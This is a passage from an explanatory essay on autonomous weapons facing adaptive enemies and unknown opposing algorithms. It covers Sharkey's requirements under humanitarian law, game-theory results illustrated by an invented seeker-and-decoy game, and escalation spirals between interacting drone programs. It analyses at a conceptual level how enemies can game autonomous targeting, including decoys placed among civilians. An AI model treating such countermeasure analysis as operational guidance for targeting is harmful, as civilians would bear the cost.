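# Autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies and unknown opposing algorithms

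## The problem and where it was first stated

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces already use some. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists mines, the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone. The makers of such a weapon design and test it against the enemy they expect. In war, the enemy may study the weapon and change its own behaviour until the weapon fails, or the weapon may meet another autonomous system whose program its makers have never seen. The law on these weapons is unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states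 failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty and gave an expert group two more years to draft a text.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a campaigner for a ban, named both dangers in March 2014. He was speaking in Geneva at a meeting that the ICRC had called, with 13 independent experts and officials from 21 states. His summary, printed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), sets out six things that a fully autonomous weapon must at least be able to do if it is to comply with international humanitarian law, the law of war:

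1. tell military people and objects from non-military ones;
2. determine whether a target is legitimate;
3. make proportionality decisions, which weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage;
4. adapt to changing circumstances;
5. handle unanticipated actions of an adaptive enemy;
6. deal with autonomous systems that run unknown combat algorithms.

Distinction, legitimacy and proportionality require legal judgement, which would be hard for a machine even if the enemy did nothing clever. The other items on the list concern a battlefield that changes. Changing circumstances are the broadest of these. A road that carried only tanks in the morning may carry refugees by noon, without anyone intending to fool the weapon. An adaptive enemy is an opponent who observes how a weapon behaves and changes tactics or equipment to make it fail. A combat algorithm is the program that decides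 how an autonomous system senses, moves, chooses targets and fires. Each side's algorithm will normally be unknown to the other, since enemies don't share their code.

Sharkey granted that an autonomous weapon might catch out a clever enemy at first, but argued that the enemy would soon adapt and "'game' the technology to make it strike unintended targets". This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that enemies find countermeasures, meaning anything they do to make a weapon miss, stop working or attack the wrong thing. A decoy that draws a missile into an empty field, for example, only wastes the missile. Sharkey argued that enemies would deliberately cause unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Proof that enemies can make a weapon miss would not show that they can steer it onto a school, and proof of either would not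 show how soon they would learn to do it.

### How Sharkey came to the argument

The worry about unknown opposing algorithms seems to have come first. Sharkey (2011), in the newsletter article *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, complained that countries were adopting military robots without any international discussion of how "the many complex algorithms will interact". The complaint took up half a sentence at the end of the article, which was about other things.

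A year later, Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, based his case for a ban on three objections: robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants, they could not judge proportionality, and nobody could hold them to account. He did not include adaptive enemies among these objections, but two of his passing examples come close. He remarked that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He also noted that the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives on radars, can check a radar signal against its database but cannot determine whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Sharkey did not yet connect the two examples, but a weapon that selects targets by signature will attack whatever carries that signature, and people have some choice over what carries it.

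Sharkey was apparently responding to a directive on autonomy in weapon systems that the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The directive listed possible causes of failure, including jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys, "other enemy countermeasures or actions" and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Sharkey reproduced the list in the slides of a January 2013 lecture, *ethical and IHL issues in military robotics* (2013), and attacked it in an article on the website of the United Nations Association in Britain. In the article he asked how anyone can fully test a system against "adaptive, unpredictable enemies". He also objected that the department appeared to ignore the likelihood that American robots would meet similar machines from other sophisticated powers. He wrote that when machines with unknown programs meet, the outcome is unpredictable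 and could harm civilians.

The same article also contains an argument for autonomy. A well-equipped opponent can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on, but a drone that needs no link can keep operating. So autonomy is partly an answer to an adaptive enemy, and forces that give it up for fear that the enemy will exploit it remain vulnerable to jamming.

In May 2014, Denise Garcia read the list, with one change, to a meeting of states at the United Nations. She was speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns on these weapons and counted Sharkey as a member. Sharkey had presented the six items as minimum requirements and judged that computing was unlikely to meet all of them in the foreseeable future, whereas ICRAC (2014) presented them as things that fully autonomous weapons are unable to do. ICRAC was more careful than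 Sharkey about gaming, claiming only that an adaptive enemy "could" trick the technology into firing on unintended targets.

None of these texts supports the gaming claim with an experiment or a case from combat. Sharkey offered only an argument, illustrated with hooded teenagers, as part of his case for a ban. That case also relied partly on the state of computing in 2014, when, by his account, automatic target recognition worked only on objects such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea. AI has improved greatly since then, so that part is now dated. His claims about enemies and unknown programs hold up better because they do not depend on the weapon having limited abilities. A more capable weapon may well face a more capable enemy, and more complex programs on each side have more ways to interact. In 2014 the ICRC printed Sharkey's summary as his own responsibility, but in a 2025 paper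 it made both points itself, naming deceptive countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with enemy weapon systems among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

### Autonomous, adaptive, reliable

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the particular target. A UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has worked on the wording for years. Its draft definition in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) covers a weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026, as the group was finishing its text, its chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

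In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, breaks down what it means for a weapon to "select" a target. For the Harpy, people decide in advance that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble a library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. The weapon then flies over an area, compares the signals it detects with the library and dives on a match. No human picked the particular radar it attacks, but the weapon can only test whether a signal resembles a stored one, and countermeasures exploit that limit.

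Writers on the subject also use "adaptive" for at least three different things.

A weapon can change its behaviour in response to its sensors while following fixed rules. The Harpy, for example, aborts its dive if the target radar stops emitting. The ICRC found in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that existing autonomous weapons generally use simple, rule-based software to select and attack targets.

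A weapon can replan when its surroundings change, using its goal and a model of those surroundings to compute a new course of action. A drone that calculates a route around a storm in its path is adaptive in this sense, although its goal and its method of calculation stay the same.

A weapon can also learn during use, so that experience in the field alters its program. A spam filter does this when it updates its criteria for junk mail each time someone marks a message. The military equivalent would be a recognition program that adjusted its model of an enemy vehicle after every mission. Learning before use is different, because the resulting program can be as fixed in flight as a hand-written rule. The Israeli SPICE-250, for example, has a target-recognition mode that, in Sari's description, learns the features of target types before a strike and then matches them against data from its seeker.

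Sharkey's fourth requirement does not specify which of these he meant, and the difference affects how much a weapon's users can know about it. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what it will do in a given situation. The ICRC divides predictability into knowing how the system works and knowing what the outcome will be. For example, a person who lays a simple mine can know how its fuse works but not who will step on it or when. The outcome of using any autonomous weapon is somewhat uncertain because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning can add uncertainty about how the weapon works.

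Reliability is defined "under stated conditions", so a success rate applies only to a particular set of conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article that answers critics of these weapons, argues among other things that the critics treat reliability as a simple measure. That complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who quotes a single success rate in the weapons' favour. The rate may not hold under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti gave the 2014 meeting an example, which the ICRC volume also prints. A self-driving car designed for California would probably do less well in Switzerland, and would cause a good deal of trouble in Great Britain, where people drive on the left.

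### Searching for failures and stumbling into them

The Swiss did not lay out their roads to confuse Californian cars. An adaptive enemy would. Suppose that testers try a weapon in many kinds of situation, where D(s) is the share of tests in situation s and p(s) is the chance that the weapon fails there. The reliability they measure is

R = 1 − Σ D(s) · p(s).

A weapon that always fails in one of a thousand equally common situations and works in all the others has a measured reliability of 99.9 per cent. If an enemy discovers the bad situation and stages it in half of all encounters, reliability falls to about 50 per cent, although the weapon and every p(s) are unchanged. If the enemy could stage it every time, reliability would be zero. The test result was accurate for the mix of situations in the test, but the enemy has changed that mix.

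For the failure in that example to matter, the enemy has to find it and be able to produce it often and easily enough. A flaw that appears only when six tanks drive in a perfect circle is of little use. How bad the problem is in practice depends on how hard those two steps are, and most of the disagreement about adaptive enemies is about that difficulty. Human soldiers also have exploitable habits and fall for decoys. Sharkey's reply was that a human in the control loop can notice that a system is behaving oddly and step in. One might add that a flaw in a program is present in every weapon that runs it, so an enemy who finds it in one weapon has found it in all of them.

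An unknown combat algorithm can do damage even when nobody is searching for a weakness to exploit. Sharkey's 2013 slides illustrate this with two Amazon sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, a book that had cost about $50. Each seller apparently used a program that set its price based on the other's. One program set its price at 0.998 times the rival's, just enough to undercut it, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Each rule is simple and harmless by itself. The prices ran away because the two rules interacted, and testing either program alone against ordinary, stable prices would not have revealed the problem. The example shows only that such loops occur, not that weapons are prone to them.

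The two problems can overlap, since the unknown opposing system may itself be learning how to win. They still need separate treatment, partly because keeping a weapon's program secret makes its flaws harder for an enemy to find but also prevents either side from checking beforehand how its machines will behave when they meet the other's. The incentives also differ. An enemy who has found a way to fool a weapon wants it to keep failing, whereas two governments whose machines have started a fight that neither ordered may both want it to stop.

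A weapon that adapts won't necessarily cope with adaptive enemies or unknown opposing algorithms, because it can adapt only in ways its design allows. A rule-based weapon has only the responses its programmers wrote, and an observant enemy can learn them. A weapon that replans will plan competently for the wrong situation if its sensors have been deceived or if its model cannot represent what the enemy is doing. Adapting to one kind of surprise also doesn't guarantee adapting to another. Righetti described walking robots that could recover from a hard, unexpected shove, but the two-legged ones could not walk reliably over unknown, uneven ground, though they may have improved since.

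Learning during use widens the range of possible responses but also creates problems. The weapon needs to detect that it has failed, and a munition that destroys itself on the wrong target cannot learn from the mistake. The enemy supplies part of the experience from which the weapon learns, and can try to make it misleading. Each change also makes the program less like the version that the testers saw, and ICRAC made the related objection that an autonomous weapon cannot adapt predictably. Against another learning system, both programs are changing at once, and what worked in the last encounter may be wrong in the next. In practice, much of the adaptation may happen outside the weapon, when engineers on each side study failures and send out new software, and the organisation that learns faster then has the advantage.

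Sharkey thought that testing for unanticipated circumstances was not viable, but several kinds of evidence bear on how serious the two problems are. Game theorists have proved theorems about idealised contests, and computer scientists have trained programs to beat strong game-playing AI. Armed forces have run simulated dogfights, flight trials and war games. Past wars and the war in Ukraine provide evidence from real combat, though the records are much messier.

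## What game theory proves about fighting an opponent who learns

Game theorists study contests in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does, so they routinely consider enemies who adapt. They have proved how good a result a player can guarantee against such an enemy, and they have found limits on how well anyone can learn to predict one. The difficulty in applying these theorems to weapons is nearly always that combat may not meet the conditions they assume.

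### Seekers and decoys

Most of this can be seen in one invented example. A weapon can carry a thermal seeker, which homes on heat, or a visual seeker, which looks for the shape of a vehicle in a camera image. The enemy can protect its vehicles with thermal decoys, which give off heat, or visual decoys, which look like vehicles, and has the money for only one kind at a time. These are the probabilities that the weapon hits a real vehicle:

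| | Thermal decoys | Visual decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal seeker | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Visual seeker | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose the enemy has so far used visual decoys. The makers choose the thermal seeker, test it against visual decoys and correctly measure a success rate of 0.9. Once the enemy works out what is hitting its vehicles, it switches to thermal decoys and the rate falls to 0.2, even though every component of the weapon works as designed.

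In game theory, "always use the thermal seeker" is a policy, a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. The enemy's best response, the policy that does best against that one, is to use thermal decoys. Switching the whole stock to visual seekers doesn't solve the problem, because the enemy goes back to visual decoys and holds the weapon to 0.3.

The way out is to be unpredictable. Let p be the probability that any given weapon carries a thermal seeker. Its chance of success is then

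- against thermal decoys: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p
- against visual decoys: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. At that point p = 5/12 and both are 0.55. If five weapons in every twelve carry thermal seekers, in random order, the enemy cannot push the average success rate below 0.55 with any choice of decoys or any pattern of switching between them. This holds even if the enemy knows the proportion, as long as it doesn't know which seeker the next weapon carries.

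The enemy has a matching policy. By fielding each kind of decoy half the time, it holds the thermal seeker to (0.2 + 0.9)/2 and the visual seeker to (0.8 + 0.3)/2, which are both 0.55. So 0.55 is the most that one side can guarantee and also the least to which the other can hold it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always coincide in a two-player game with finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). If A is the table of results, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their moves, then

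max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = v.

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) defines a policy's exploitability as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best-responding opponent. Thermal-only has an exploitability of 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, visual-only has 0.25, and the 5/12 mixture has none. In the makers' test against visual decoys, however, thermal-only scored 0.9 and the mixture would have scored 0.55, so a buyer who ranked the designs by that test would pick the most exploitable one. To measure exploitability, testers need an opponent that searches for a policy's worst case. Researchers later built roughly this when they trained programs to attack strong Go players.

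The mixture scores 0.55 whether the enemy adapts brilliantly or keeps using visual decoys out of habit, although thermal-only would score 0.9 against the habitual enemy. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) objects to worst-case play in general because it assumes that opponents will try to minimise one's payoff even against their own interest, which results in "exceedingly conservative play". He proposes treating an opponent as rational only with some probability. The objection has some force in war, where enemies are hostile but also have other goals. It does not affect the guarantee, which covers every choice the enemy could make within the table, whatever the motive.

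### The move nobody listed

Suppose the enemy has a third option that the designers did not think of, such as smoke that hides both heat and shape, and either seeker succeeds against it only one time in ten. The mixture then succeeds with probability 0.1p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.1 for every p, so the guarantee falls from 0.55 to 0.1 and changing the proportions cannot restore it.

The minimax theorem still holds, since this is a different game with a value of 0.1. Every policy in the new game, including thermal-only, has a worst case of 0.1 and therefore zero exploitability. A weapon can be unexploitable in this technical sense and close to useless. The enemy has also become perfectly predictable, because smoke is its best move whatever the weapon does, but predicting smoke doesn't help a side that can't counter it. A new row in the table would help, such as a seeker that works through smoke,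 though the enemy will then start looking for a fourth column.

One of Sharkey's requirements was that an autonomous weapon handle the unanticipated actions of an adaptive enemy. The minimax policy does this without any forecasting if the enemy's possible countermeasures are known and only the next one is uncertain. Testers can check the guarantee by measuring each cell of the table. The guarantee doesn't cover a countermeasure that nobody listed, and nothing in the original table limits how bad its effect could be.

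### Predicting an enemy who is predicting you

A side that could forecast the enemy's next choice could hit more than 55 per cent of the time. If it knew that thermal decoys were coming, it would send visual seekers and hit 80 per cent of the time. Could a good enough learning program make such forecasts?

No program can forecast accurately against every enemy. For any rule that gives a probability for thermal decoys in the next engagement, there is a possible enemy who fields thermal decoys whenever the rule puts their probability at one half or less, and visual decoys whenever it puts it higher. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half every time, however much data the rule has. This enemy has to know the forecasting rule, or behave by accident as if it did. Nachbar gave this argument in a 1996 working version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, and the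 1997 paper built a more general result around the same conflict.

His main theorem concerns two players who are both trying to be reasonable. Suppose each side in the seeker game thinks the other is doing one of three things: always choosing thermal, always choosing visual, or tossing a coin every time. Either side could soon tell from the record which of the three it faced. But to use that knowledge, it has to watch for a while and then switch, which is not one of the three. So if both sides are competent, each does something the other had ruled out. Adding "watch, then switch" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then becomes more complicated and is again missing from the list.

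Nachbar proved that this happens for a broad class of lists, which he called neutral. Roughly, a neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the two sides alike, and includes trivial variants of every behaviour on it. For such lists, no beliefs let both sides learn to predict every behaviour on the list and also find a best response on it. The theorem assumes an endlessly repeated game in which both sides know the payoffs and neither has a move that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. The players must also be impatient enough, though in some games, such as matching pennies, the result holds however patient they are. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The seeker game is matching pennies with uneven stakes.

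This result is weaker than it may sound. Nachbar wrote that he was not claiming that failure must occur or is even likely, "only that failure cannot be ruled out". He generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), Norman answered that players need only be able to learn to predict optimal play, which is less than Nachbar had required, and showed that this is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers. These include coordination games, in which both players gain by making their choices fit together, but using decoys against an enemy is not much like that.

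Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion by adding uncertainty about what the other side wants. In the seeker game, the enemy might not know how much more a thermal seeker costs than a visual one, and the weapon's owners might not know how much the enemy values each vehicle. A rational player will toss a coin between two moves only if its forecast makes them exactly equally good. If the private costs and values could be any number in some range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so each player makes a definite choice. But an opponent who forecasts well will foresee that choice and pick the move that beats it. The first player's forecast is then wrong, so at least one of the two must be forecasting badly.

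That simple version covers players who think only about the current round, but the theorem extends to players who plan ahead. It applies to a finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria use every move, with payoffs altered slightly and privately, once, before play begins. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's observed actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other's behavior. It is less clear how often the bad forecasts occur, because the frequency is almost every period in the manuscript but "a positive fraction of the time" in the published abstract.

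The theorem shows only that at least one side fails to forecast the other, so one side may still forecast well. Choices can also follow a regular pattern on average even when individual rounds are unpredictable. An analyst reviewing a year of records might find thermal seekers in five-twelfths of the attacks and thermal decoys in half of the defences, as the equilibrium requires, even though neither commander could have predicted the other's choice on any given day. Accurate statistics about past engagements are therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast the next one.

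### Learning from results

A learning weapon might do without forecasts and favour whatever has been working. Computer scientists usually judge such a learner by its regret, the difference between its results and those of the best single action it could have stuck to. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that the standard way of calculating regret is inadequate when the opponent reacts to the learner's actions.

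Suppose an enemy starts with visual decoys and, after ten engagements, switches to whichever decoy beats the seeker it has been seeing. Over 100 engagements, using only the thermal seeker scores 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.2 = 27 hits. Standard regret compares this with what the visual seeker would have scored against the same sequence of decoys, which is 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75, so the regret is 48 hits. But an enemy who saw only visual seekers would have kept using visual decoys, and the visual-only policy would have scored 100 × 0.3 = 30, three more hits than thermal-only.

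Arora and his colleagues called this second quantity policy regret. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the player had acted differently and the adversary had reacted to that. A later paper, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), also says that the standard measure has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. A program can even achieve very low standard regret by provoking the enemy into making every option fail, because its choices then do no worse than the alternatives.

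Their first theorem on policy regret shows that, for any learner, some adaptive adversary can make the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the proof, the learner has some probability p of opening with a particular action. The adversary punishes the learner in every later round if it opened with that action, and never punishes it otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then about p per round, whereas sticking to some other action would have incurred no loss. With two seekers to choose from, p is at least one half for one of them. In military terms, the first use of a weapon might prompt the enemy to move everything underground for good, and no later choice by the weapon would undo that.

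The adversary in that proof never forgets. A learner can do much better if the adversary reacts only to the learner's current action and the m actions before it. The learner repeats one action for a block of more than m rounds and records only the block's average result. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary is responding only to the current action, so the average is mostly a fair measure of what that action is worth. An ordinary learning algorithm then treats each block as one round. When the learner sees only the result of the action it took, policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

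It shrinks slowly. With two actions and an enemy whose memory goes back five rounds, the leading term of their bound is about 12.8 × T^(2/3). For 1,000 engagements that comes to 1,280 lost hits, more than could possibly be lost, so the bound guarantees nothing. For a million engagements it allows a loss of about 13 per cent. These are upper limits, and Arora and his colleagues did not know how much better an algorithm might do. Policy regret also compares the learner only with sticking to one action. In the example above, the 5/12 mixture would have averaged 55 hits while both single seekers scored 30 or less, so a learner with no policy regret could still be doing badly.

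They also describe an adversary who has a copy of the learner. A standard algorithm called EXP3 gives each action a probability and raises it when the action does well. An adversary who runs the same calculations can set each action's loss equal to its current probability, so an action gets worse as EXP3 comes to favour it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing at random and keeps losing in every round, whereas playing any single action throughout would have lost very little. An enemy who captured a weapon that learned in use, and could see what it had observed, would be in a similar position to this adversary.

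### Exploiting a model of the enemy

The weapon's owners can also compromise between the safe mixture and relying entirely on a forecast. Suppose they think the enemy will stay with visual decoys, but want to limit the damage if they are wrong. Raising the share of thermal seekers from 5/12 to 1/2 lifts the success rate against visual decoys from 0.55 to 0.6 and lowers it against thermal decoys from 0.55 to 0.5. In this small game, any further increase in the thermal share also raises the first rate by as much as it lowers the second. Using only thermal seekers therefore gains 0.35 over the safe mixture if the forecast is right and loses 0.35 if it is wrong.

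Larger games can offer a better trade-off between exploiting one opponent and staying safe against others. Johanson and colleagues studied two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They watched several poker programs play, typically for five million hands, built a model of each and calculated an approximate best response to it. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it, but lost an average of 142 over all eight opponents, including A60. The best responses to the other six modelled programs all lost to A60, even though a near-equilibrium player beat it by 93 without trying to exploit it.

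They then tried a restricted Nash response. They assumed that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible, and solved the resulting game. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. They set p for each opponent so that the policy could lose only about 100 per hand in the worst case, as calculated in a simplified version of the game. The new policy won 582 against A60, far less than 2,170, but it averaged 78 across all eight opponents, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium player. They found that giving up a little of the gain from exploiting an opponent made the policy far less exploitable.

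Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, used the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 from it, while the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less. With restricted responses, the drop was from 111 to 105. An enemy's minor software update is roughly that kind of change, so a countermeasure tuned to the last version of a weapon may lose much of its advantage against the next one. This can help either the defender or the attacker, depending on which side is doing the tuning.

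*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can exploit an opponent without risking any of its guaranteed value when the opponent makes certain mistakes, which the paper called gifts. An earlier paper had conjectured that this was impossible. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes the 2015 algorithms as keeping track of the gifts received so far, so that the player can risk what it has gained from them.

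The seeker game as it stands contains no gifts, because the mixture's success rate is exactly 0.55 against either kind of decoy. But suppose the enemy sometimes forgets to put out decoys, and either seeker then succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Each lapse gives the weapon's owners 0.40 more than the guarantee. They can send a purely thermal weapon next time without their average falling below the guarantee, because even if it meets thermal decoys, the two attacks will average (0.95 + 0.2)/2 = 0.575.

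If the owners accept a very small expected loss relative to the safe mixture, the weapon can learn to exploit some enemies. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that begins close to the safe mixture, puts a little weight on a learner, and doubles that weight each time the record suggests that the mixture is doing badly compared with the alternatives. Its theorem requires a safe policy that uses every option fairly often, as the mixture does. In the seeker game, the owners would expect to finish at most one hit behind the 5/12 mixture over a whole campaign, whatever the enemy did. If the enemy followed a fixed schedule that left an opening, they would gain in proportion to the length of the campaign, minus a loss from learning that grows roughly with its square root. This gain is guaranteed only against enemies whose choices don't depend on what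 the weapon does, and the hidden constants make the guarantee weak in a short campaign.

Most of these methods depend on how the player constructs its policy. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the program instead calculates the worst case of each finished policy before using it, and discards any that could lose more than a set budget. If the model of the opponent is wrong, the program gains less, but its expected loss stays within the budget. Li and Huang tested this on small games, mainly a toy version of poker with 288 decision situations. One test opponent played badly at first to lure the program away from equilibrium, then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25.

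The worst-case check took only milliseconds, but confirming that an opponent had a weakness was slow. Li and Huang estimate that it takes on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent makes some move 28 per cent of the time rather than the equilibrium 10 per cent. Against 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread out, the program had found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. All 12 played fixed policies. An enemy who changes decoys every few weeks may never supply 1,000 observations of the same behaviour.

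More observations don't always help either. In poker, a player who folds never shows the cards. Guo (2026) proves in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that when the choice of action affects what gets revealed, estimates based only on revealed hands converge on the wrong value, and the confidence interval shrinks around it. Something similar would happen in the seeker game if the owners of thermal weapons could identify the enemy's decoys only after a successful strike. Suppose the enemy uses each kind of decoy half the time, and strikes succeed with probability 0.2 against thermal decoys and 0.9 against visual ones. Thermal decoys would then make up only 0.1/0.55, or 18 per cent, of the identified cases, and owners who took that record at face value would keep buying thermal seekers. Guo's remedy is to play some hands in a way that forces the cards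 to be shown, while keeping the worst-case result above a floor. The floor holds against adaptive opponents, but here too, learning the opponent's true habits requires those habits to stay the same.

It is hard to see how any of this would scale up to a battle, because the methods have limits even in games whose rules everybody knows. Li and Huang's check works because a computer can search their small games completely. In large games, nobody can inspect the whole tree of possible moves at once, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) points out. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes existing methods as often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling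 in such games "quite limited" to date.

### From the theorems to combat

Worst-case results apply to an enemy who has already found the best response. A real enemy has to work it out, build it and get it to the front, and the thermal-only weapon keeps scoring 0.9 until then. If f is the share of the campaign that passes before the enemy adapts, the weapon averages 0.2 + 0.7f, which beats the safe mixture's 0.55 whenever f is more than one half. With 200 weapons to fire, the average is about 0.73 if the enemy needs 150 attacks to adapt, and 0.27 if it needs 20. So an exploitable weapon can be the right choice for a short war or against a slow enemy, but the theorems don't show how fast the enemy will adapt. Some opposing programs may have a best response that no other program can compute; mathematicians have found such programs in infinitely repeated games.

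The impossibility theorems on prediction are also easy to overstate. Foster and Young's players learn only from each other's observed actions. Armies also have spies, intercepted messages, prisoners and captured equipment, any of which might reveal an enemy's next move directly. Soldiers aren't perfectly rational, and an opponent can learn their habits. The theorems do rule out a general assurance that a weapon's learning algorithm will come to predict any enemy it meets, so a maker offering an assurance would need to say which kinds of enemy it covers.

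The guarantee of 0.55 also depends on firing the weapons in a random order, which people are bad at producing. If crews fire thermal weapons at night and visual ones by day, still in the proportion of five to seven, an enemy who notices will match its decoys to the time of day. The average success rate then falls to (5 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.3)/12, or about 0.26. The guarantee also requires the success rates in the table to be accurate. If the visual seeker's true success rate against visual decoys is 0.1 and the tests put it at 0.3, the 5/12 mixture guarantees only about 0.43.

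The table also leaves out harm to civilians. It counts only hits on real vehicles, so a strike on a family is scored as an ordinary miss. Suppose the enemy places its heat sources in occupied houses, and every thermal weapon that misses strikes one of them. When the enemy fields thermal decoys, the mixture still achieves its guaranteed hit rate of 55 per cent, but a third of all the weapons fired (5/12 × 0.8) strike houses. Visual-only would strike none of those houses, although its guaranteed hit rate is just 30 per cent. Designers could include civilian harm in the payoffs and solve the game again, which would produce a different policy. To do so, they would have to anticipate the danger to the houses and decide how many missed vehicles to accept to avoid striking one.

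## What happens when two secret programs react to each other

In the seeker game, whatever one side gained the other lost. By contrast, two armed patrols on a disputed border may both prefer to avoid a battle, even though each wants to come out ahead. They can still end up fighting if each side's machines treat the other's moves as provocations.

### Two factors that neither side can multiply

Suppose that sides A and B both patrol the border with autonomous armed drones, and give every hostile action a strength, with a warning shot counting as 1. A's makers wanted to deter attacks, so their program answers each action it perceives at 1.2 times its strength. B's makers wanted to calm things down, so theirs answers at 0.9 times. A fires a warning shot, B answers at 0.9, and A answers that at 1.08. If a and b are the two factors, then after n such exchanges

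strength = (a × b)ⁿ.

Here a × b is 1.08, so the strength doubles about every nine exchanges and reaches about 47 times its starting value after 50. If B answered at 0.8 instead, the product would be 0.96, and after 50 exchanges the strength would fall to about 0.13 times its starting value.

The fight grows if the product of the two factors is above 1 and fades if it is below. A's makers know that their factor is 1.2, so they can calculate that a fight will fade against any opponent with a factor below 0.83, but they don't know whether B's factor is that low. B's makers have the same problem but are less likely to notice it, because their program always gives back less than it receives. If they ran two copies of it against each other, the product would be 0.81, every incident would fade, and they would conclude that their program calms fights. Prices rose in the same way with the two book-pricing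 programs on Amazon, even though one always undercut the other.

Each program applies its factor to what it perceives, which may not be what happened. Suppose B responds with the safer factor of 0.8, but its sensors overstate A's actions by 10 per cent. B's factor is then effectively 0.88 and the product 1.056, so a warning shot grows about fifteenfold in 50 exchanges although nobody has changed either program. False alarms can also sustain a fight that would otherwise end. With a product of 0.96 and one false alarm of strength 1 in every exchange, the level of violence climbs towards 25 instead of falling to zero.

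The danger depends heavily on how fast the exchanges happen. At one exchange a day, 50 exchanges take seven weeks, so diplomats have time to talk and each side has time to estimate the other's factor from its replies. At one exchange a second, they take 50 seconds. If a commander needed a minute to notice the problem and stop the drones, the strength would by then have reached about 100 times its starting level.

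The model leaves out the fact that drones and ammunition run out. If neither side can act at a strength above 20, growth stops after about 39 exchanges, though by then both are fighting with everything they have. The model also leaves out programs' ability to disengage. If B's program ignores anything weaker than 2, a warning shot has no consequences, while an action of strength 3 still sets off the spiral. Such a threshold is useful, but it means that a hundred encounters below it reveal little about a stronger one. Real programs also needn't respond in proportion, and armies fight over objectives as well as replying to each other. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how often real weapons would get into such a spiral.

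A side can also gain a margin of safety without seeing the other's code. A program that answers at half strength is safe with any opponent whose factor is below 2. But an adaptive enemy may notice this and learn that it can hit hard and expect only half as much in return.

### Accidents that nobody could have listed

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures well before the debate over autonomous weapons. His book *Normal Accidents* argues that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains the theory and applies it to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

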